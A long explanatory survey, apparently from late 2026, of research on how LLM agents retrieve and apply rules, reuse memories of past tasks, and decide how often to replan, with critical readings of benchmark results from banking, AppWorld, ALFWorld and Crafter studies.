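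A fixed sequence of steps can cause the same problem. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues designed a coding system, *Code Like Humans* (2025), in which four agents extract the evidence, search the index, check the codes and apply the guidelines, always in that order. Eng and colleagues ran a version of it with Opus 4.6. It scored 0.560 on rare codes, compared with 0.354 for their own agent, which could choose its next step. But on the injury records it scored between 0.010 and 0.027, compared with between 0.276 and 0.363 for their agent. Eng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the fixed design, which could not retrieve the linked codes for cause and place.

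PLM-ICD, a classifier that does not use the manual, did better than every agent on common codes. It was trained on past MIMIC-IV records and scored 0.656 on common codes of all types, compared with 0.577 for Opus with tools. It probably learned the habits of the hospital's coders along with the rules. Matching the reference codes is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a system follows the manual.

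### Having the right rule and misapplying it

The clearest way to separate finding the rules from applying them is to give the model every document it needs. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) did this for 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The bank's rules are spread over 698 short documents, and a task requires about 19 of them and nearly ten tool calls on average. With no documents, agents completed about 2% of the tasks. With command-line search, which worked best, they averaged 19%. When the input included the required documents, the average rose to 32%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 39.7%.

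Almost nothing worked on the banking tasks without retrieval. Perfect retrieval would have added another 13 points, but two-thirds of attempts would still have failed. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question when given the evidence. Those questions mostly require reading once the evidence is supplied, while the banking tasks still require a long series of correct decisions.

Giving the models more text than they needed lowered their scores. With the whole collection in the input, about 195,000 tokens, the best score was about 12%, and the models did worse than agents that had to search for the rules.

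Some of the failures involve the order of actions. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. An agent could have read both policies and still made this mistake if it didn't work out how one action would affect the next.

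In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 65 office tasks, each with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. They changed the rules for every task so that a model could not rely on a handbook it had seen before. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement of its task, about 13 on average. Of the 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 36.2%, and most of the leading ones scored below 25%. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the top scores, so many failed attempts had missed only one.

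Surge AI, which created the benchmark, describes how Claude Opus 4.8 tried to check a company's expenses. The handbook required a manager's approval for anything over $5,000. The agent flagged a $7,500 charge, found a message approving it, and looked up who had posted the message. It was the junior analyst who had spent the money, but the agent confused him with the finance controller and cleared the expense. The agent had already found the rule and the relevant facts, so another search would have helped only if it led the agent to recheck who had approved the charge.

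Scores on the banking tasks have risen since Shi and colleagues tested them. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3% as of December 2026. That is higher than any model in the original study scored with the right documents in its input, although the test setups may differ. Nobody appears to have published results for a model newer than GPT-5 on Soni and colleagues' coding and sentencing tasks. The closest comparison for coding is Opus 4.6, which found roughly 45% of the reference codes on the 150 records that Eng and colleagues chose. The best GPT-5 system found 37% on a different sample, which was probably easier.

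## Reusing lessons from past tasks: AppWorld

An agent can have the right manual and still misapply it. Developers have tried to address this by giving agents an experience memory, a store of past attempts, or of lessons drawn from them, that an agent can consult during a new task. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) tested one at IBM on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as shopping online and sending payments. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the test tasks on its own, and 89.3% when its input included 191 guidelines that it had written after earlier tasks.

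### What an agent can keep from a past task

A fact in a manual, such as the new name of a function, is correct for every task that needs it. A record of past work is less reliable, because it mixes a procedure that may carry over to a new task with names, dates and file paths that will not. For example, an agent could retrieve the right record of an earlier payment and still send the new payment to the earlier recipient.

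Developers store experience in several forms. A full trajectory records every action and result in an attempt. Trajectories take up a lot of space. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests recall from about 500 of them, which total roughly 115 million tokens. A lesson is a short piece of advice. In an example from *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), an agent that removes items from a shopping cart one at a time could learn to use the single command that empties the cart. A workflow is a routine with placeholders instead of specific values. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), web agents wrote such routines from their own successful attempts, starting with simple ones such as finding a place by its name.

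In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of giving an agent the same old trajectory: in full, as a general summary, or as a short note for the new task. The note lists which steps still apply, which values the agent must look up again, when to ignore the old trajectory, and what to check at the end. They built 2,391 test tasks from tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already solved, changing some details in most cases. The table shows how many percentage points each form of memory added to the success rate.

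| Change from the old task | Full trajectory | General summary | Note for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +26.9 | +18.2 | +29.6 |
| Small (one detail) | +19.3 | +15.6 | +28.6 |
| Medium (two or three details) | +9.7 | +10.2 | +24.5 |
| Large (four or more details) | +2.2 | +5.3 | +20.1 |

The full trajectory helped nearly as much as the note when the task stayed the same, but hardly at all after large changes. With large changes, the agent used an outdated value on 46.9% of tasks with the full trajectory and on 10.9% with the note. Some of the note's advantage may come from planning, because the model reads the new task before it writes the note. Li and colleagues did not test notes written without an old trajectory.

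### Tasks in AppWorld

AppWorld simulates nine apps and about a hundred people who use them. The agent writes programs that operate the apps through 457 commands, known as APIs. A typical task takes about ten API calls and 50 lines of code, according to *ProST* (2025). After each task, software checks whether the apps ended up in the right state.

The tasks come from templates called scenarios, such as buying a shirt in a given color and size. Each scenario has three versions with different details. Task completion is the share of tasks that pass every check, and scenario completion is the share of scenarios in which all three versions pass. If DeepSeek's failures were independent, its 79.8% task completion would imply about 51% scenario completion. Its actual scenario completion was 64.3%, so its failures cluster in certain scenarios.

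Jayaram and colleagues collected experience from 147 practice tasks and tested the agents on 168 others. They also ran some models on a harder set of 417 tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) explains that this set requires two apps, Amazon and Gmail, that are absent from the practice tasks.

### From past attempts to guidelines

IBM's system builds its memory in four stages:

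1. The agent attempts the practice tasks, and the system saves every trajectory.
2. The same model reads each trajectory and writes one to three lessons. The benchmark's checker supplies the information on whether the attempt succeeded. DeepSeek produced 290 lessons, 228 from successes and 62 from failures.
3. Software groups related lessons, and the model merges those that give equivalent advice into one guideline. Each guideline keeps a count of the lessons behind it, which the researchers call its support. DeepSeek's lessons became 191 guidelines, of which 144 came from a single lesson.
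4. When a new task begins, the harness supplies either all the guidelines or a selection. The selection contains those with a support of at least three, plus some whose source tasks resemble the new one.

Many attempts teach the same thing, so without merging, a search for the ten most relevant lessons might return ten versions of one lesson. No person or stronger model helps write the guidelines, but stage 2 relied on an automatic verdict that many real jobs lack.

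IBM also uses this memory in its products. In a recorded case from one of them, an employee asked an assistant to claim $42.75 for a meal and supplied the receipt as a HEIC image, which needed conversion. The assistant tried to submit the claim before converting the image, and it called the submission tool twice in 13 steps. The system derived a guideline from this trajectory to convert unsupported receipts before submission. When another employee later supplied a TIFF receipt, the system retrieved the guideline, and the assistant converted the file to PDF and submitted the claim once, in 10 steps. The lesson carried over to a different file type, but this is a single example, and Jayaram and colleagues don't treat the saved steps as a measurement.

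Several attempts can also produce the same wrong lesson. One guideline with high support was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it took a full first page for the last one and missed the rest. The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page is empty. Completion of hard tasks then rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. Those figures match 42 and 46 of the 63 hard test tasks, so a person apparently improved the memory after seeing a test failure. The system could not find the error itself, because support measures only how often a lesson recurs.

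### Gains for six models

Each model in this table used guidelines that it had written itself. The numbers in brackets are the numbers of guidelines.

| Model | No memory | All guidelines | A smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% (207) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | not tested | 94.6% (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% (72) | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% (191) | 85.7% (47) |
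| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% (87) | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% (199) | 55.4% (about 29) |

DeepSeek's scenario completion rose by 16.1 points, to 80.4%. GLM-5 did not improve. Gemma completed about two more tasks with all its guidelines but did worse with a small core set.

Most of these figures come from single runs, which vary considerably by chance. When the researchers repeated a DeepSeek run with nothing changed, about 32 of the 168 tasks had a different outcome. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the difference between two identical runs has a standard deviation of nearly six tasks, or 3.4 points. DeepSeek's gain of 16 tasks is therefore probably real, as is the gain of 19 tasks for gpt-oss with all its guidelines, but GPT-5.5's gain of five tasks could easily be chance. The best evidence is from the harder test set, where DeepSeek's score rose from 60.4% to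 72.9%, a gain of about 52 tasks.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that guidelines mainly help with tasks a model almost solves, and that they don't enable a weak model to solve hard tasks. Their results only partly support this. With selected guidelines, the weaker model, gpt-oss, solved 20 hard tasks instead of 12, while DeepSeek solved 49 instead of 42. The conclusion about weak models is based on scenario completion, where gpt-oss completed two hard scenarios instead of one.

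The full set of guidelines raised DeepSeek's token use by 78%, from 148,000 to 263,000 per task. Almost all of the increase came from rereading the guidelines at every step. The agent took only about one more step per task, so extra attempts don't explain the higher score. A condition with irrelevant guidelines of the same length would still have been useful, because the prompt alone can change the score considerably. ACE, a rival memory system, uses a version of the agent with a longer prompt, which scored 72.0% without any memory, almost 8 points below IBM's. ACE's memory added 8.4 points, close to the 9.5 points from IBM's.

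### Does the right amount of memory depend on the model?

The IBM study's central claim is that the best amount of memory is "a property of the model". DeepSeek improved steadily as it received 12, 19, 47 and then 191 guidelines, while gpt-oss did best with about 29. GLM-5.3-Flash, which the researchers tested in a different harness, also improved with more guidelines. It scored 87.8% without memory, 88.4% with 29 guidelines and 93.2% with all 164, averaged over two runs each.

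The evidence that a weak model needs fewer guidelines is thinner. gpt-oss solved seven more tasks with the selected guidelines than with the full set. If its results vary from run to run as much as DeepSeek's do, that difference is only about 1.4 standard deviations. The researchers also tried four settings on the test tasks and reported the best, which makes a lucky result more likely, though a second run of that setting scored nearly as high.

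A model's strength doesn't predict its gain well either. GLM-5 and GLM-5.3-Flash had almost the same score without memory, but only GLM-5.3-Flash improved with its full set of guidelines. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models, solved seven more tasks with only 12 guidelines, and nobody tested it with more.

Another difficulty is that each model wrote its own guidelines. A model that fails 60% of its tasks may write worse advice, so gpt-oss might do better with fewer guidelines because many of its own are bad. Giving DeepSeek's guidelines to gpt-oss would help separate the two explanations. The 29 guidelines were also chosen partly for relevance to each task, so comparing them with 29 random ones would show whether the smaller number mattered.

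The same caution applies to the advice to keep rare lessons. DeepSeek gained only five tasks from 12 heavily compressed guidelines, compared with 16 from all 191, and the paper attributes the difference to the 144 guidelines that came from single lessons. But DeepSeek gained ten tasks from the other 47 alone, and adding the 144 brought six more, about one standard deviation. GLM-5.3-Flash's results give somewhat better support for keeping everything.

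### Training a model to use old attempts

IBM's models were not specially trained to use a memory. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training helps, using small open models in two text-based simulations. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as putting a clean plate in a cupboard, and in ScienceWorld it does school science experiments. The memory held full trajectories, mostly from a scripted expert program, and the harness put the two most relevant ones into the model's input.

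The models were trained only on easier kinds of task and tested on harder kinds. The table shows Ministral 3-8B's success rates on the harder tasks, averaged over three runs. "Ordinary" training examples did not include retrieved trajectories, while "with retrieval" examples did. Both versions could use the memory during the test.

| Memory during the test | ALFWorld, ordinary | ALFWorld, with retrieval | ScienceWorld, ordinary | ScienceWorld, with retrieval |
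|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attempts at the same kinds of task | 68.3% | 91.8% | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Only five of these per kind | 50.8% | 83.6% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Attempts by a larger language model | 65.6% | 90.2% | 33.9% | 38.0% |
| Expert attempts at easier kinds of task | 29.5% | 41.5% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| The model's own first attempts | 31.1% | 60.7% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Nothing | 31.1% | 30.6% | 14.6% | 3.1% |

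Training with retrieval helped a lot when the memory contained the right kinds of task, and much less when it didn't. In ALFWorld, even 15 trajectories were nearly enough. In ScienceWorld, training with retrieval made the model dependent on its memory. It scored 3.1% with nothing to retrieve, compared with 14.6% for the model with ordinary training.

Self-generated memories doubled the trained model's success rate in ALFWorld, which is surprising because they came from 61 first attempts that had all failed. The model may have learned which actions to avoid, but the attempts were at the same test tasks, so they may also have revealed where objects were. In ScienceWorld, self-generated memories brought no clear benefit, and adding them to the expert attempts lowered the score from 47.9% to 29.7%.

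Ferraz and colleagues also tested how often to retrieve, using models without extra training. With four trajectories, Ministral completed 64.2% of all ALFWorld tasks when the harness retrieved once at the start, and 63.8% when it retrieved again before every action. On the harder tasks, repeated retrieval lowered the score from 65.0% to 55.7%. The researchers suggest that replacing the examples mid-task removes the context behind the agent's earlier decisions.

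### Reuse and reasoning

As test tasks become more similar to stored ones, the score measures reuse more than reasoning. Test and stored tasks can be very similar in ALFWorld's official test, where ordinary training raised a 7-billion-parameter model to 94.1%, above the scripted expert's 89.6%. Ferraz and colleagues therefore made their own split between easier and harder tasks, but the best memory in their table still contained solved examples of the harder kinds. Replacing these with examples of easier kinds cut the ALFWorld score from 91.8% to 41.5%, so most of the benefit depended on having seen a similar task solved.

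The tasks in *Beyond Retrieval* are even closer to their sources, since each is an old task with at most a few changes. A gain of 27 points from a trajectory for an unchanged task shows that an agent can follow a worked solution, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle an unfamiliar problem.

AppWorld is a better test because all three versions of each test scenario are in the test set, so the agent hasn't practiced on a copy with a different name or date. The practice tasks share apps with the 168 main test tasks, but DeepSeek gained more on the harder set, which has unfamiliar apps (12.5 points, compared with 9.5 on the main set). Its guidelines must therefore contain more than solutions to particular tasks. They probably help with conventions that many apps share, such as dividing results into pages. Jayaram and colleagues also found that the similarity between a task and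 its retrieved guidelines did not predict whether the task would improve. The average similarity was 0.463 for tasks that improved and 0.468 for tasks that got worse.

Reuse is still valuable, since much office work consists of similar jobs with different details. An agent that files expense claims doesn't need to reason from scratch each time. But a company can't assume the same gain on jobs its agents have never done.

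### Reminders during a long task

An agent may also forget what happened earlier in the same task. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second model, the memory agent, to monitor the working agent. After every step, the memory agent reads the eight most recent messages and updates a list of facts, failed attempts and successful fixes. It then either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next input or leaves that input unchanged.

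In one customer-service task, a passenger claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. Without a memory agent, the working agent later paid compensation based on the passenger's claim. With a memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on the verified record.

The memory agent was always Claude Opus 4.6. The tests were Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming and system tasks on a command line, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service.

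| Working agent | Terminal-Bench alone | With reminders | τ²-Bench alone | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet gained more, but it received help from a stronger model at every step. Running Opus alone would have worked better on τ²-Bench and almost as well on Terminal-Bench, without a second model. Having Opus remind itself is a fairer test of memory, and the gains there were two tasks out of 85 and seven out of 278, which could be chance.

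The ablations don't show that the timing of reminders matters. In tests with Sonnet on τ²-Bench, the full system scored 61.2%, and a version that had to give a reminder at every step scored 61.5%. A version that gave advice without keeping a list scored 60.8%, as did Mem0, an existing memory system that retrieves stored items by search. Showing the agent the whole list at every step scored 58.6%. Wu and colleagues emphasize an average that weights the three service domains equally, on which their system leads by 0.8 points. That lead is too small to support their claim that choosing when to stay silent makes the system more reliable.

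A memory agent that makes poor decisions can hurt performance. Using an untrained 27-billion-parameter model as the memory agent slightly lowered the average score on a set of terminal tasks, from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the model raised the score to 0.734. In a related approach, *REM* (2026) retrieves lessons from past coding tasks only when the agent appears to be struggling.

### Fetching exact records by label

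A harness can also shorten a long history without losing its details. *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Memex that stores them outside the context. One command moves old material into a store and leaves behind a summary with a list of labels. Another retrieves the material under a given label, word for word. Memex uses these labels instead of ranking by similarity, so the agent gets exactly the item it requests, provided it chose a useful label earlier.

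In one example, an agent fixing a bug in a mathematics library had searched the files, read two excerpts of code and written a script that reproduced the bug. This work took up about 5,400 tokens. Memex replaced it with a summary of about 300 tokens, which gave the next steps and six labels. If the agent needs the faulty code again, it can fetch the excerpt without repeating the search.

The researchers tested Memex on a version of ALFWorld modified to require memory. The agent could look around only once per task, and the harness cut its summaries to 300 tokens, so it had to fetch the names of locations from the store. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 24.2% to 85.6% and reduced the largest working context from about 16,900 tokens to 9,600. The trained agent compressed its history about three times per task, down from 6.5, and fetched old material six or seven times, up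 from about once.

The model clearly learned to use the store, but the main comparison is between Memex before and after training, and training also teaches a model how to do household tasks. Ferraz and colleagues reached 94.1% on the standard ALFWorld without any memory. Measuring the store's own contribution would require comparing Memex with an agent that has the same training but keeps only summaries. That agent would also need longer summaries, because the 300-token limit would exclude many of the details that Memex can fetch.

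## Planning every few steps: the Crafter experiments

An agent's plan can go out of date as soon as the agent starts to act. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, September 2025, revised February 2026) varied how often a language model rewrote its plan while playing the survival game Crafter. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.379 when it planned every four steps, 0.349 when it planned at every step and 0.343 when it never planned. The researchers then trained a smaller model to decide when to plan.

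### Crafter and the graph search

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, as a test for reinforcement learning. The game generates a new map for each run, and the player sees only the area nearby. The player has 17 actions and tries to unlock 22 achievements while finding food and water, sleeping and fighting off monsters.

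Many achievements depend on earlier ones. To make a wooden pickaxe, for example, the player has to collect wood, place a table and stand next to it, as *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) explains. The longest chains are seven levels deep, according to *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that includes a text version of the game. SmartPlay's instructions leave out some quantities, such as the eight stones needed for a furnace. A model's first plan can therefore contain errors that show up only when an action fails.

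Llama played Crafter through *BALROG* (2024), a framework that connects language models to games. At each step, the model read a description of the terrain, resources and creatures around it and replied with one action. Its input held at most the last 16 observations. When the model wrote a new plan, the harness deleted the old one.

Paglieri and colleagues built the other game, Partially Observable Graph Search (POGS), themselves. The agent has to reach a target in a network of linked points but sees only the points near its position, so a promising route may lead to a dead end. The researchers counted how often the agent backtracked, or returned to points it had already visited.

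### The benefit and cost of a new plan

In the paper's framework, the agent decides at each step whether to write a new plan, writes it if so, and chooses an action. One model does all of this in a single reply. The decision dₜ is 1 if the agent writes a new plan at step t and 0 if it keeps the old one. The context cₜ is everything the model reads at that step, including the current observation and recent history.

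The benefit of a new plan is the planning advantage:

A_plan(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)]

Here pₜ is the new plan and pₜ₋₁ is the old one. V is the total future reward the agent can expect if it continues from this context with a given plan, and E is the average over the new plans the model might write. Suppose an agent is walking toward iron when a zombie appears. If it can expect two more achievements under the old plan and an average of three under a new one, the planning advantage is 1. The advantage can be negative, because the new plan may be worse than the old one.

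The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

- **C_tokens** is the cost of writing the plan. It equals k_tokens · |pₜ|, where |pₜ| is the plan's length in tokens and k_tokens is the price of one token.
- **C_latency** is the loss caused by the time that planning takes. It is practically zero here because both games wait for the agent, though it matters in environments that keep moving.
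- **C_noise** is the loss from instability, as when an agent keeps switching between goals. It equals k_noise · f_p · (1 − Q̄_p), where f_p is how often the agent plans, Q̄_p is the average quality of its plans, and k_noise sets the size of the effect.

The agent should plan when the advantage of planning outweighs its drawbacks. The instability term implies that frequent planning does more damage when the plans are poor and none when they are perfect.

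The formula explains why planning too often might hurt, but it can't predict the best interval. Paglieri and colleagues call instability a conceptual cost and don't measure plan quality or estimate k_noise. The formula may also count some harm twice. A bad new plan lowers the expected reward V, so the planning advantage already includes part of the instability cost.

The researchers call a plan's loss of value as it ages "plan drift". A broad plan, such as finding iron to the east, stays useful longer than an exact series of moves but gives less guidance. Plans drift faster when the world is changeable or when they rest on false beliefs. Errors from false beliefs grow as the plan reaches further ahead, even if nothing unexpected happens. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model became less accurate as the number of future actions it had to predict rose from one to three.

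### A toy calculation

A small calculation, which is an illustration and does not come from the paper, shows how these effects can produce a best interval. Suppose a plan loses d for each step of its age, and each new plan costs c, including any disruption it causes. (These are new quantities, unrelated to dₜ and cₜ.) If the agent plans every k steps, the plan's age runs from 0 to k − 1, so its average age is (k − 1)/2. The cost of each plan is spread over k steps. The average loss per step is therefore:

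loss = d(k − 1)/2 + c/k

With d = 0.01 and c = 0.08, the losses are:

| Planning interval k | Loss from old plans | Cost of new plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| 16 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.08 |

In this example, planning at every step is as bad as planning every 16 steps, though for opposite reasons. The best interval is √(2c/d), which is 4 here. Because of the square root, it changes slowly. If plans went out of date four times as fast, it would only fall to 2.

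The loss is also fairly flat near its minimum. An interval of 2 or 8 is only 0.01 worse than an interval of 4, so an experiment needs many games to detect the difference. If making a new plan adds less loss than one step of drift (c is smaller than d), planning at every step is best. This may partly explain why some other experiments, including tests on the game BabyAI, favored an interval of one.

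Real plans lose value at an uneven rate. A plan to collect wood may stay good for 30 steps and then become useless when a zombie arrives. An agent that could recognize when to replan should therefore do better than one that replans at fixed intervals.

### Planning intervals without training

Paglieri and colleagues first tested Llama-3.3-70B without any special training. It played each game 100 times at each interval. On planning steps it wrote a plan and then an action, and on other steps it wrote only an action. They give exact Crafter scores for these settings:

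| Planning interval | Score | Approximate achievements (of 22) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never plans | 0.343 | 7.5 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 8.3 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 7.7 | 38,836 |

The achievement counts depend on the score being the share of all achievements unlocked. If it is, planning every four steps yielded about two-thirds of an achievement more than planning at every step. The graph of all the intervals has the same shape, peaking in the middle and declining as planning becomes more frequent.

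The differences in score are small enough that chance may have contributed to them. Suppose scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.15, or about three achievements. With 100 games per setting, the difference between two settings would have a standard error of 0.021, and the lead of 0.030 for planning every four steps would be 1.4 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the lead would be 2.1 standard errors. Choosing the best interval after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate its lead.

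The gap between planning at every step and never planning is only 0.006, which is almost certainly too small to mean anything, but planning at every step used 69 times as many output tokens. It also used 3.4 times as many as planning every four steps, which did at least as well. It is less certain whether planning at every step hurts performance in Crafter.

The POGS results give more direct evidence of instability. Success was again highest at intermediate intervals. Agents that planned at every step backtracked the most, and agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that constant replanning makes an agent keep changing direction, while a moderate number of plans keeps it on course. This is plausible, but an agent that fails to find the target also wanders for longer and has more chances to backtrack. Backtracking per step would therefore be a better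 measure of instability than backtracking per run.

### Other models and games

The researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and added three text adventures from TextWorld. They report that planning at an intermediate frequency worked best in all three environments, but the detailed results are less consistent.

Llama-3.1-8B performed sharply worse the more often it planned, in both Crafter and TextWorld. That fits the formula, since a small model writes poorer plans, and writing them often should hurt its performance more. Compared with planning at the best interval, never planning hurt the 8B model's performance less than it hurt the 70B model's.

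Gemini also did much worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to put around its own thinking. This part of the drop is more a fault of the prompt than of frequent planning. In POGS, Gemini did best when it never planned or planned every 16 steps, which nearly always meant planning once, at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the game is too easy for such a model to need plans. In TextWorld, planning helped only moderately, and the results were noisy.

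These exceptions weaken the paper's claim that each task has a "Goldilocks" planning frequency, neither too high nor too low. The best frequency evidently depends on the model as well as the task, and may be close to zero for a capable model on an easy task. All three models are modest by the standards of late 2026, and Gemini played with its reasoning turned off. A model that reasons at length before each action might gain less from a written plan, or might write plans good enough to make more frequent replanning worthwhile.

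An interval of four actions also doesn't carry over from games to office work or programming, because actions differ in how much they change. A Crafter action is one move or one attempt to craft something, so four may take the player only a few squares. Four actions by a coding agent might include reading a file, rewriting a function and running the tests, after which the old plan could be badly out of date.

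*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), an October survey of agents that operate computers and robots, still lists how long an agent should act before replanning as an open question. It recommends measuring reaction delays, wasted actions and computation used, along with success. The Crafter study measured more of this than most studies, since it reported output tokens and backtracking.

### Planning mixed with reasoning

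A deeper problem with the comparison between intervals is that the prompts changed both how often the model planned and how often it could reason in writing. On planning steps, the model had to write a high-level plan and could include reasoning about how to solve the task. On other steps, it had to choose an action and write nothing else. An agent with an interval of four therefore revised its plan on one step in four and did no written reasoning on the other three, while the agent that never planned did none at all.

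As a result, the scores can't show how much of the benefit of planning comes from having a plan. Some of it may come from occasionally reasoning before acting. A better test would let every agent reason briefly at every step and vary only how often it rewrote the plan.

The same problem affects the comparison with ReAct, the standard loop in which an agent writes a thought before each action. Paglieri and colleagues describe planning at every step as similar to ReAct and conclude that such methods do worse than less frequent planning. But a ReAct agent may think only about its next action, and its earlier thoughts normally stay in its input. The agent in their experiments had to write a high-level plan for the whole task at every step, and the harness then deleted the previous plan. This setup probably encourages the agent to change direction. The result is much stronger evidence against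 rewriting the whole plan at every step than against reasoning at every step.

The short history may matter too. The agent has only 16 observations in view, so a plan also works as a memory. It can record where the agent saw iron long after that observation has disappeared. Agents with a full history might need to plan less often for this purpose.

### Training a small model to decide

Asking untrained models to plan "when necessary" did not work. They interpreted the instruction inconsistently and often planned in a fixed pattern. The researchers therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to plan.

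1. Llama-3.3-70B played 1,024 games of Crafter as a teacher. For each game, the researchers drew a planning interval between 2 and 12 steps. They also varied the instructions, using 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of plan, such as the next subgoal or the overall strategy.
2. The 8B model learned to imitate these games. One version learned both the plans and the actions, with a prompt telling it to write a new plan only if it had none or the old one needed changing. Another version learned the same actions with all the plans removed.
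3. Both versions then played Crafter themselves and improved through reinforcement learning on the game's rewards. Two more copies of the 8B model went straight to this stage without seeing the teacher's games.

| Training of the 8B model | Score, never plans | Score, decides when to plan | Tokens, never plans | Tokens, decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 | 992 | 1,870 |
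| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 | 505 | 10,819 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 | 878 | 1,714 |

Without the teacher's examples, the model that could plan scored 0.064 lower than the one that couldn't, and wrote more than 20 times as many tokens. Paglieri and colleagues think a model of this size can't produce useful plans on its own, so reinforcement learning has few good plans to reward.

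With the examples, planning helped a lot. The planning version led by 0.057 after imitation and by 0.089, or about two achievements, after reinforcement learning, so nearly two-thirds of its final lead was there before reinforcement learning began. Since both versions had imitated the same actions, the plans must have made the difference. They may have helped the model learn by giving reasons for the teacher's actions. The planning version also stayed closer to the original model during training, so it may have lost fewer of its general abilities.

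The trained 8B model scored 0.387 and the untrained 70B model scored 0.379 at its best planning interval, which is effectively a tie. The small model used 85% fewer output tokens, and each of its tokens takes far less computation. However, it had been trained extensively on Crafter, and the large model had not. The comparison shows that training for a particular game can replace a lot of planning during play, but it doesn't show that choosing when to plan saved the tokens.

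Testing that would require another 8B model, trained in the same way but made to plan every four or ten steps. The researchers did not include one, so their results are much stronger evidence for training with plans than for letting the model choose when to plan.

The size of the final lead is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers write that the two models trained with both methods eventually plateaued at similar levels, with the planning model ahead mainly in the early and middle parts of the game. That is hard to reconcile with final scores of 0.387 and 0.298. They attribute the plateau to weak survival skills, which include finding food and water and building a shelter.

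### When the trained model planned

Reinforcement learning made the model plan less often. The median distance between its plans rose from 12 steps to 14, and the average rose from about 13 to 23, with wide variation. Both are much longer than the four-step interval that suited the untrained 70B model. In the toy formula, a best interval of 14 instead of 4 would require the ratio of c to d to be 12 times as high. A simpler explanation is that a model needs less guidance from a plan once it has learned the game.

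Some of the agent's decisions were sensible. In one game, it interrupted its work when its food was low and planned to look for something to eat. Once it had eaten, it wrote a new plan to make better tools. In another game, it planned to make an iron pickaxe and collected the iron, but tried to make the pickaxe without a furnace nearby. The plan had mentioned the furnace, so replanning more often might not have helped.

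To judge these decisions more systematically, the researchers had GPT-5 mini review plans from 100 games. It judged that the trained model completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% before reinforcement learning, and replaced 41% for a good reason, up from 35%. These improvements are modest, and roughly 39% of plans still fell into neither group. The true share may be higher because some plans could belong to both groups, since the judge was told to count a new plan as justified if the old one was complete.

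The learned frequency also depends on how the model is trained. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and in a separate test the researchers varied its strength. The model learned to plan only once, at the beginning of the game, when the penalty was weak, and kept attempting invalid actions when it was strong. Results were similar across intermediate strengths. How often a trained model plans therefore doesn't directly measure how often it should plan.

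### Penalties for writing plans

In the paper's framework, training subtracts a penalty, C_tokens, from the reward whenever the agent writes a plan, so that the agent plans only when it expects the plan to add more reward than the penalty removes. In practice, early penalties for frequent planning, long replies and invalid actions often made the agents stop planning altogether. The researchers therefore removed the explicit penalties and relied on the game's rewards to discourage wasteful plans.

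They later ran a separate experiment with penalties of 0, 0.001 and 0.005 per token. If an achievement is worth one point, as in the standard game, the penalty for a 100-token plan is a tenth of an achievement at the lower rate and half of one at the higher rate. Both penalties made the agents write fewer and shorter plans, but the scores hardly changed.

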